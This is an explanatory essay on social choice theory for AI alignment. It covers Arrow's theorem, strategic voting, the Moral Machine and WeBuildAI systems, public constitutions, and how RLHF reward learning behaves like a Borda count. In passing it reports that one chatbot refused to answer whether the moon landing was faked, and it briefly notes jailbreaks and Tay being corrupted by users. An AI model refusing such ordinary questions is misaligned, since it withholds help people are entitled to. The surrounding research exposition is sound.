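One way to avoid breaking the circle arbitrarily is to draw lots, but equal chances don't quite match the votes. Against a certain win for Spend, an equal draw loses by a little over one vote on average. The draw picks each option a third of the time. Spend ties with itself, Moderate loses to Spend by 34 votes, and Keep beats Spend by 30.

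A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no option, and no other lottery, beats on average in this way. Call the chances of Spend, Moderate and Keep *s*, *m* and *k*. The winning margins are 34 for Spend over Moderate, 36 for Moderate over Keep, and 30 for Keep over Spend, so the lottery's average margins are:

- against Spend: 30*k* − 34*m*
- against Moderate: 34*s* − 36*k*
- against Keep: 36*m* − 30*s*

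None of these three margins may be negative. A lottery can't beat itself, so the margins weighted by *s*, *m* and *k* must add up to zero. Since every option has some chance of being drawn, each margin must then be zero. Solving gives *s* : *m* : *k* = 36 : 30 : 34. These add up to 100, so the chances are 36% for Spend, 30% for Moderate and 34% for Keep. Each option's chance equals the margin between the other two.

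A maximal lottery always exists, as Halpern and colleagues explain, and when there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses it with certainty. In the original profile, the AI would therefore choose Moderate. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models already answer somewhat randomly, and that it may be fairer not to give everyone the same answer to a controversial question. Lotteries are better suited to a chatbot that answers the same question many times than to a reservoir, where the AI draws a policy once a year and at least 65 residents will have preferred another policy to the one drawn.

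### Arrow's theorem

Each of these rules has a flaw, so it's natural to look for a better one. Kenneth Arrow asked instead which properties a rule could have at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile. If we allow ties, one person can rank three options in 13 ways, so even three people have 2,197 possible profiles.
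- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking matches in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

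Arrow proved that with more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

The proof relies heavily on independence, which breaks a rule up into separate votes on pairs of options. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, counts the possible rules for three people and three options, without ties. There are more than 10^168 ways to assign a collective ranking to every profile, but only eight satisfy independence and weak Pareto. Three of these each follow a single person, one follows the majority, and one follows the minority unless everyone agrees. The other three each do the opposite of what one particular person wants, again unless everyone agrees. Majority rule fails because it can produce Condorcet's circle, and minority rule fails because it produces the same circle in reverse. The three contrary rules fail on similar profiles, so only the three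 dictatorships remain.

In an example with 100 residents and no ties, a group *prevails* on a pair of options if the collective ranking follows the group's preference when all its members prefer one option and everyone else prefers the other.

A group that prevails on one pair of options prevails on every other pair. Suppose it prevails for Spend over Moderate, its members rank the options Keep, Spend, Moderate, and everybody else ranks them Moderate, Keep, Spend. Everyone prefers Keep to Spend, so the collective ranking must be Keep, Spend, Moderate. The group therefore also prevails for Keep over Moderate, since only its members prefer Keep. The same argument applies to the remaining pairs.

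All 100 residents together prevail, by weak Pareto, so there is a smallest group that prevails. Suppose it has at least two members, and split it into two parts. Suppose also that people hold the three rankings from the circular profile above: the first part ranks Spend, Moderate, Keep; the second part ranks Keep, Spend, Moderate; and everyone outside the group ranks Moderate, Keep, Spend. The whole group wants Spend above Moderate, so Spend goes above Moderate. Only the second part wants Keep above Moderate, and it is too small to prevail, so Moderate goes above Keep. Only the first part wants Spend above Keep, and it is also too small, so Keep goes above Spend. The result is a circle rather than a ranking, so the smallest group that prevails must have only one member, say resident 17.

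The remaining step is to show that no group can prevail against resident 17. Suppose some group without 17 could prevail for Moderate over Keep. Suppose also that 17 ranks Keep > Spend > Moderate, the group ranks Moderate > Keep > Spend, and everyone else ranks Keep > Moderate > Spend. The collective ranking then puts Spend above Moderate because 17 prevails, Moderate above Keep because the group prevails, and Keep above Spend because everyone agrees. This ranking is circular again, so no such group can exist, and resident 17 is a dictator.

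### Ways around it, and what each one costs

Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. Few want to give up weak Pareto, because that would allow a fixed ranking that ignores everybody. Few want to give up non-dictatorship either, because that would allow a rule that always follows a single resident's ranking.

Giving up unrestricted domain is more attractive. The three policies lie on a line from releasing most water to releasing least. In the original profile, every resident has a favourite point on that line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side, a pattern called single-peaked preferences. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a proper ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. With an even number, ties can cause problems, but adding one fixed imaginary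 ballot solves them. If the 100 residents are ordered by their favourites, the 50th and 51st both want Moderate. The circular profile doesn't fit this pattern, because 32 residents prefer both extremes to the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves a group towards single-peaked preferences, so it may help for an AI to let residents talk before it polls them. But if the policies also differ in price, or in which streets get water first, they may no longer fit on a single line.

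Relaxing social ordering doesn't help much. Suppose strict preferences in the collective ranking must still be transitive but ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets the other conditions then gives vetoes to the members of some group. The ranking puts one option strictly above another if everyone in the group prefers it, and never does so if any member prefers the other option. For everyone to count equally, the group must be all 100 residents. They don't agree unanimously on any pair of policies, so the AI would learn only that the three are tied.

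In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley prefers that an AI leave some comparisons open, and proves that it must leave at least two open when the preferences form a circle. Suppose the reservoir AI accepts Spend over Moderate and Moderate over Keep, and is unsure only about Keep and Spend. Transitivity then commits it to Spend over Keep, so the comparison isn't open. Leaving two comparisons open makes the AI consistent, but it must still decide what to do with the water. Eckersley's suggestions include asking a human, choosing at random and looking harder for a better option.

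The remaining condition is independence, and Conitzer and colleagues conclude that it is the one to weaken if a rule is to use only rankings and avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Borda violates independence. In the original profile, Spend has 90 points and Keep has 85. If the 25 residents who rank Moderate first, Keep second and Spend third swap their top two, Keep rises to 110 and passes Spend, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a weaker condition that Borda meets, under which the choice between two options may also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them.

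Arrow's best-known reason for independence was that a candidate who dies after polling shouldn't affect the choice among the living. But the political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the condition also excludes people's opinions of options they can actually choose. In the 2000 American presidential election, it forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, though Nader was on the ballot. Mackie seems right insofar as where people place Moderate is some evidence of how they see the other two policies. But this evidence is weak because it depends on which options happen to be on the list. An AI that writes its own list could change the result by adding an option that nobody wants.

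People can also supply more than a ranking. Suppose each resident grades every policy from "excellent" to "terrible", and the AI ranks policies by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this meets versions of all five conditions rewritten for grades, since comparing two policies requires only the grades of those two. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem didn't cover such ballots. However, grading works only if residents mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Amartya Sen proved that numerical utilities don't help either, unless we can compare them between people.

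### Voting against your own preferences

Arrow assumed that voters report their preferences honestly. Under plurality voting, the 25 residents who prefer Moderate have a reason to misreport theirs. If they vote sincerely, Spend, their last choice, wins with 45 votes. If 15 of them switch to Keep, Keep and Spend tie at 45. The next resident to switch makes Keep win, and so gets their second choice instead of their third.

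More elaborate rules have the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five people rank four candidates, and C beats A on Borda points, 10 to 9. One voter's true ranking is A, C, B, D. By reporting A, B, D, C instead, she takes two points from C and gives one each to B and D, who are too far behind to win. A then wins 9 to 8. Borda reportedly answered such complaints by saying his scheme was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, two medieval advocates of similar methods, recommended oaths.

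Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no voting rule design entirely removes this problem. Their result applies to any rule that accepts every combination of rankings, always picks a single winner and allows at least three different options to win. Under such a rule, either one person's preferences always decide which of these options wins, or there is some combination of rankings in which somebody gains by misreporting their own.

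Lotteries fall outside this version of the theorem, but people can still manipulate a maximal lottery by misreporting their preferences. With the original preferences, it chooses Moderate with certainty. If the 30 residents who favour Keep pretend to like Moderate least, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the lottery becomes 50% Keep, 40% Spend and 10% Moderate. Any of those residents who finds Moderate nearly as bad as Spend would prefer this lottery to a certain Moderate outcome.

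Misreporting can also backfire. When a Spend voter falsely ranks Moderate last to lower its Borda score, Keep gains a point. Only 21 of the 45 Spend voters need to do this for Keep to win, which is the result they like least. People who don't know how others will vote therefore have less reason to misreport, but Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on such ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

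Single-peaked preferences also help here, because the AI can then choose the middle voter's favourite. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a chatbot's reply deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the system takes the average, the dissenter can lower the score from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the score stays at 6 whatever the dissenter reports. This protection assumes that evaluators only want the final score to be as close as possible to the one they think is right.

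### What the theorems prove about an AI's objective

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect ordinal rule, one that turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meets his other conditions. It doesn't establish how often a reasonable rule will fail. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far, at least for AI, when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. On the original ballots, Moderate is the Condorcet winner, the Borda winner and the middle voter's favourite, and the fact that some other set of rankings would produce a circle is no reason to reject Moderate.

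An AI that has to pick one policy also doesn't need to rank all of them, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner. With the circular ballots, a designer can defend Spend, a lottery or a fixed default, but can't honestly present any of them as simply what the residents want.

An AI that already knows people's preferences may be able to escape Arrow's result, at least in part. Arrow required a rule to handle every profile because he imagined choosing it before anyone had learned what people prefer. An AI that knows the actual 100 rankings needs an answer only for those. Arrow also defended independence partly on the ground that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, but a system that predicts people well might be able to learn them. Eckersley similarly suggests that Arrow's result rests on two constraints that may not apply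 to AI systems: that we can't compare different people's preferences, and that people must have an incentive to report honestly. The first point holds if an AI can really make such comparisons, but honest reporting is a condition of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, not of Arrow's.

If the residents' true preferences split 35, 33 and 32 in the pattern above, the majority preference is circular and there is no Condorcet winner, even if the AI knows the profile perfectly. Arrow's theorem also has versions for a single profile. They replace independence with the requirement that if people's preferences over two pairs of options form the same pattern, the collective ranking must treat the pairs alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement is easy to reject, because it prevents a rule from treating a transfer of money from rich to poor differently from one from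 poor to rich when the preferences form the same pattern. Rejecting it means letting the AI weigh something besides preferences, such as equality, and somebody has to choose what that is. Arrow's original theorem still applies to a company that installs the same system in a thousand communities for twenty years, since the company must settle on a rule before it knows the profiles.

Behaviour is also only indirect evidence of what people want. Jack buys cigarettes but wants to quit, so an AI that watched only his purchases would misjudge his preferences. People can also change their behaviour to influence the AI. If residents learn that it infers their preferences from their water meters, anyone who wants Spend has a reason to leave the sprinklers running.

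## Systems whose rules were built from public votes and judgments

A voting rule needs voters' preferences, but some decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail, must be made too quickly to collect them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning in advance how people would vote and letting a summary of their preferences decide. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. In the data, 1,303,778 visitors made 18,254,285 choices, or about 14 each.

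### Averaging 1.3 million people

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as female doctor, elderly man or dog.

For each visitor, the system estimates a preference vector, a list of 23 weights for how much each feature matters to that person. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. If β stands for the weights and x and z for the features of two outcomes, the predicted chance that the person picks x is Φ(β·x − β·z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 84% if x scores 1 point higher. To learn the weights, the system looks for those that make the visitor's actual answers most likely.

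The system then averages the 1.3 million vectors. In a new dilemma, the car would use the average weights to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues built this as a proof of concept, and meant it only for cases where no technical solution can avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't determine the choice.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule makes no difference at the last step. If we generate rankings from the average vector, with the same random variation as before, the top-scoring outcome is a winner under plurality, Borda and many other common rules. In the reservoir community, three rules produced three different policies. The rules agree here only because averaging has already removed the disagreement among the 1.3 million people, leaving rankings that vary randomly around those of one average person.

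Noothigattu and colleagues measured how much the averaging loses by comparing it with a Borda count on rankings sampled from the individual models. The winners matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. The comparison doesn't test whether the individual models were right, and they were probably rough. In a test with simulated people and 20 features, 30 comparisons per person led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time. The real visitors faced 23 features and made about 14 comparisons each. The researchers expect much of the noise to cancel out, which is plausible for careless clicks but not for a bias that most visitors share. People who choose to visit such a website may also differ from the other people the cars could hit.

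The design usefully combines each visitor's answers into a single vector, which enters the average once. Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned obscenities from its most talkative users, had no such step. Suppose the reservoir AI learned from residents' messages in the same way. If 95 residents send one message each and five send 40 each, those five supply 200 of the 295 messages, or about two-thirds. Counting each person once prevents this, as long as the system can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

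Visitors don't have quite equal influence, even though each contributes one vector to the average. The model assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so a visitor who answers very consistently gets larger weights, which pull the average further, than one who has the same priorities but often wavers.

### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) work out how a minority fares when a system averages preference vectors. For simplicity, they assume that there are two groups, that everyone within a group agrees, and that every vector has length 1.

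Suppose each reservoir plan has two features, water for gardens this summer and water kept in storage. Of 100 residents, 70 care only about gardens, so their vector is (1, 0), and 30 care only about storage, so theirs is (0, 1). The average is (0.7, 0.3). The groups disagree whenever one plan provides more garden water and the other more stored water. Under the average, the plan with more stored water scores higher only if the extra water it stores is more than 7/3 times the extra garden water the other plan provides.

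How often that happens depends on which plans come up. Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The minority's share of disputes is then the angle between the average vector and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. Here those angles are 23.2° and 90°, so 30% of the residents win 25.8% of the disputes. The same formula gives a larger shortfall when the groups disagree more:

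| Angle between the groups' vectors | Pairs of plans they disagree about | Disputes the 30 residents win |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

If the groups want exactly opposite things, the average points the same way as the majority's vector and the minority wins nothing.

The assumption about directions matters a lot, because in a real reservoir a litre released is a litre no longer stored. The two advantages are then always equal, so their ratio never reaches 7/3 and the 70 win every dispute, even though everyone has been honest. A separate majority vote on each dispute would also give the 30 nothing. Averaging can therefore protect a minority better than voting, even if it gives them less than a proportionate share.

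Strategic reporting can remove that protection. Suppose the 70 pretend to dislike stored water and report roughly (0.90, −0.43). Their false weight on storage cancels the honest weight of the 30, so the average becomes (0.63, 0), which ranks plans just as the majority does. Neither group can then gain by changing its report alone, so this is a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each group makes one definite report.

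Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium, because it can always choose a report that makes the average exactly equal its own true vector, whatever the minority reports. An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. For a minority of 30%, the limit is 154.6°. Beyond that limit, at least one group has a reason to change its report for every pair of definite reports.

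Probably few Moral Machine visitors did anything like this, since they judged random dilemmas instead of reporting weights and had little reason to think a car would act on their answers. But Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group could do it without conspiring. Each would only need to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, which would be easier to find out if a carmaker announced that it would use the result.

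One alternative is random dictatorship, in which the system draws one person at random and follows that person's vector. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the system draws that person. If the reservoir AI draws again for each decision, the 30 win 30% of disputes on average. The drawback is that each decision ignores everyone but one person. If a company drew only once for a whole fleet of cars, it would apply one person's morals to every accident.

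The other alternative is a median, either coordinate-wise or geometric. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. Among the 100 residents, the middle weight is 1 for gardens and 0 for storage, which is the majority's vector. No individual gains by lying, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, doesn't reliably remove the incentive to lie. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula would be enough, and also want people with conflicting values to have ways to debate them.

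### Virtual democracy and food donations

The general method behind the Moral Machine system is called virtual democracy. A system learns a model of each person's preferences, predicts how that person would rank the options in a new case, and feeds the predictions into a voting rule. Other researchers took a similar approach, using surveys to set priorities for kidney transplants.

*WeBuildAI* applied virtual democracy to a smaller and better-informed group. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries, and each donation could go to any of hundreds of them. A few dozen people took part, including donors, delivery volunteers, representatives of recipient organisations, and the nonprofit's employees. They compared pairs of possible recipients, and the system used their answers to build a model of each participant. When a donation arrives,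 the models rank the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings.

Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. *WeBuildAI* found that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved procedural fairness. These results are much better evidence than Moral Machine's that a model can stand in for a voter, at least on a narrow question the voter knows well.

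The trial provides less evidence about conflicts of interest. Recipient organisations helped decide who receives food, so they had a reason to skew their answers in their own favour, which a Borda count can reward. The people who eat the food were not among the participants, so they had a say only through the organisations that feed them.

Comparing pairs also limits what people can express. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses algorithms that assign students to schools as an example to argue that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. A parent can rank the schools on a list but can't use the ranking to ask for better schools. Likewise, a reservoir resident who compares Spend with Keep can't say that the pipes leak.

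Some later work changes who the voters are. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also used the Moral Machine data, but learned one model per country because earlier work had found that grouping people by country made predictions more accurate. The country models were the voters over 100 rounds with 100 options each. If each country has one vote, a person in a small country has more influence than one in a large country, so this grouping improves accuracy but treats people unequally. According to the paper, its results don't show that such models are fit for real use.

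### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In a different approach that came with language models, people vote on general principles instead of cases. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, trains a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. The model compares possible responses using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training favours the responses that fit better. Anthropic's staff had assembled the original list. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried replacing it with a list from the public.

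The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that training on principles couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

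The researchers chose among these statements by group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two, one almost twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the second. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

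This can reverse the result of a simple count. Suppose the groups have 65 and 35 members. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 75% in the smaller scores 0.71 and fails, although 88 of the 100 people agree with it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes with less support overall.

A statement most people like can fail if the smaller group dislikes it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. The description does fit minorities too small to form their own group. If five of the 65 object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.92 and passes easily.

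Huang and colleagues merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model, 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

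One test measured how closely each model's answers to opinion questions matched those of Americans. The model with the public's constitution matched them two to three percentage points less closely for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the training did what participants wanted, since they had asked for an impartial AI and not one that shares their politics. The result also shows that designers can't judge whether an AI follows the public's wishes just by checking whether it agrees with the public.

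The experiment makes a good case that a thousand people can write most of a constitution without making the model noticeably less capable. But participants voted on each principle separately, and nothing in the process settled which principle should win when two conflict, so the hardest part of aggregation was left to the model. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

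Huang and colleagues also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without the screen had produced poor data. They expected this to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and an AI could affect their lives too.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise that OpenAI ran. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt they ranked four possible responses and explained their choice. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

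People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so it could agree with people even where the Spec is vague. The figure also applies to an older version of the Spec, since OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

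Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, without applying a voting rule to the rankings. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. One reason for the reviewers to want the final decision was that participants judged one conversation at a time and couldn't see whether a permissive rule would enable political manipulation on a large scale. But nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, along with the requirement that participants read English.

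A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), did produce an explicit formula. It used criteria that the same participants had rated for each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could also write their own criteria. For each criterion it meets, a response earns points equal to the average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion. A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average is therefore worth 12 points, while one that a single person wrote and rated at 9 is worth 9. The total is divided by the highest achievable score.

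The criteria often conflict. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the AI should leave out moral and religious commentary, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version with up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views in the sample.

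In a test with new responses to 140 of the prompts, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. This held for both earlier participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries, which is some evidence that the criteria apply beyond the people who wrote them. The scores better predicted the crowd's average ranking, matching it on about 75% of pairs, so a formula can represent the crowd fairly well and still be wrong about many individuals. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose how models behave, and warn that a higher score isn't always better.

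Anthropic has since surveyed far more people, but on different questions. It asked 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and who should control it (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. The survey has no procedure for turning these answers into rules for Anthropic's model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits its current text to named authors, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. The credits don't mention a public vote.

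This pattern is common beyond the two companies. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on "participatory AI" and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about particular settings of a system and left the main design decisions to others. The 1,002 people who voted on a constitution had more power than the 51,993 who answered a survey, because their votes determined which principles went into a model's training. Even so, the researchers who ran the vote decided who could take part, which statements to remove and how long the list of principles should be.

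## How current AI training already aggregates preferences

Most people whose judgments shape a chatbot compare two replies to the same question and pick the better one, rather than voting on principles. Training uses their choices to give every possible reply a single score. Under ideal conditions, these scores rank replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule.

### From comparisons to a trained model

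RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The developer shows an annotator two replies to a prompt and records which one the annotator prefers. Some annotators rank several replies instead, and the developer splits each ranking into pairs.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each reply *y* a score *r*(*y*). These scores are usually related to people's choices by the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In this model, the chance that a person prefers reply *y* to reply *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Each comparison adds a loss of log(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the preferred reply's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred reply leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss, which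 is equivalent to making the recorded choices as likely as possible under the model.

The developer then trains the language model to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If this works perfectly, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(*k*·*r*(*y*)). The developer sets *k*, and a larger *k* means a weaker penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In theory, the resulting probabilities follow the same formula.

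These steps don't take account of who made each pick. If 70 residents prefer Moderate to Keep and 30 prefer Keep, the Bradley–Terry model treats their answers the same as 100 answers from one wavering person who likes Moderate somewhat better. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the method assumes a shared standard that annotators report imperfectly, so it treats disagreement as noise. That makes sense when annotators are judging which of two proofs is correct, but not here, because the 30 residents who prefer Keep haven't made a mistake.

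*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is. The paper gives the example of a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on customer feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

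Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on an unlabelled mix of comparisons, some about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. The method detected the conflict between the two aims. Marking down replies with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

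### Why the learned reward follows the Borda count

Suppose that, for one prompt, annotators compare every pair of replies equally often, that there are unlimited data, and that the reward model can give each reply any score. Write P(*y*, *z*) for the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. The learned reward then ranks replies by Borda score, and the proof takes only a few lines:

- If we raise *r*(*y*) slightly, the average loss on the pair *y* and *z* changes at the rate σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − P(*y*, *z*). This is the predicted share who prefer *y* minus the actual share.
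- At the minimum, these rates add up to zero for each reply. The predicted shares for *y* against all its rivals therefore have the same sum as the actual shares, and that sum is *y*'s Borda score divided by the number of people.
- Count a comparison of *y* with itself as a tie, which adds ½ to both sums. The predicted sum is now *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *f*(*t*) adds up σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over every reply *z*, including *y*. The function *f* is the same for every reply.
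- Since *f* always rises with *t*, a reply has a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the equation from the second step to rate tournament players in 1929. Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the result for RLHF.

For the original 100 residents, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the rewards below. The last two columns come from the formula for the trained model, assuming the starting model recommends each policy a third of the time.

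| Policy | Borda score | Fitted reward | Probability after training, *k* = 1 | Probability after training, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 125 | 0.34 | 45% | 98.7% |
| Spend | 90 | −0.14 | 28% | 0.8% |
| Keep | 85 | −0.20 | 26% | 0.4% |

Keep gets the lowest reward, although 55 of the 100 residents prefer it to Spend. The fitted scores imply that about 52% prefer Spend to Keep. This mismatch occurs because no three scores can reproduce all three shares at once. More data wouldn't fix it, since the model already has the exact shares.

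The table also shows how a modest lead turns into near-certainty. At a *k* of 10, which corresponds to the usual default in DPO, the trained model almost always recommends Moderate. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had recommended Spend 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, the same ballots and the same *k* would produce about 55% Moderate and 45% Spend.

Borda favours replies that people find acceptable compared with many alternatives over replies that a narrower majority strongly backs. In the reservoir community, it selects Moderate, which no resident ranks last. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that such a rule rewards blandness, because a distinctive reply that some people love and others hate loses to one that nobody minds.

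Real training only roughly meets the proof's conditions. Stanford's textbook notes that developers may show annotators some kinds of reply more often than others, which changes the implicit rule. For instance, if annotators almost never compared Moderate with Keep, the two would get nearly equal rewards, because each beats Spend by 55 to 45. The textbook also describes DPO as raising each reply's probability in proportion to its Borda score, but the theorem proves only that the order is the same.

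To remove noise, some developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winners. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Moderate wins two, Keep wins one and Spend wins none, so Keep moves above Spend. With the circular ballots, each policy wins once, so all three get the same reward.

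### Near-copies of the same answer

An option's Borda score depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the reservoir AI adds two rewordings of Keep, and every resident ranks both directly below the original. Moderate beats each rewording by 70 to 30, so its score rises from 125 to 265. Keep beats each by 100 to 0, so its score rises from 85 to 285. Keep now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about how much water to release.

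The new winner depends on everyone preferring the original wording. If residents were evenly split among the three versions, Moderate would stay ahead of Keep by 265 to 185, but Keep would still overtake Spend, which has 180.

Near-identical options matter more for chatbots than for elections because language models write the replies that annotators compare, and they often word the same answer in many slightly different ways. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find.

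Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies and demonstrated this in a small experiment. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest. The experiment shows that the effect can occur outside the theorem. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show how common the effect is, because it used only one question and simulated annotators.

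Their fix gives less weight to replies that resemble others. They represent each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A reply's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other reply in the data. In their illustration, the space is a square with replies at three corners, and the top-right reply has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy just to its left cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights barely change. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both replies. In the Paris experiment, this kept the average scores for food, art and romance roughly the same with and without the copies.

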